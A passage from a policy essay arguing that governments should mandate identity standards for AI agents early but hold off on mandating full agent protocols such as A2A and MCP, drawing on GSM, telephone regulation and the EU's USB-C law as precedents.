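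Agent identity is the best candidate for an early mandate. Engineers have used certificates and digital signatures for decades, so a government is less likely to choose a bad standard for identity than for a whole agent protocol. Delay would also do harm if fraudulent agents led more shops to block all agents.

The identity should belong to the company responsible for the agent, not to Marta. The Aurora needs to know that the company exists, that its registration is still valid, and where to complain. People who run their own agents would also need a cheap way to register, or the rule would push them towards the large companies. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the IETF's work on authenticating automated visitors to websites, which could supply part of the technology. Several organisations should be able to issue identities under the same published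 rules, so that no single issuer, such as Visa or a ministry, could exclude an agent.

Requiring a full protocol is hard to justify now. The case for GSM was stronger because a phone and a mast have to share a radio design, and Europe had no digital networks to replace. Software can support two protocols at once, and A2A and MCP are both widely used and still changing. Requiring only a narrower interface would carry less risk, as it did when American regulators set electrical limits for telephones and left the rest of the design to manufacturers.

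A late mandate can still work if the market has largely settled on one standard. In 2022, when most phone makers other than Apple already used USB-C charging sockets, the European Union adopted a law requiring them on new phones from the end of 2024. A government might reasonably do the same for agents if one protocol had stayed stable for several years, independent companies had built compatible versions, and a large holdout was using its own format to keep customers from leaving.
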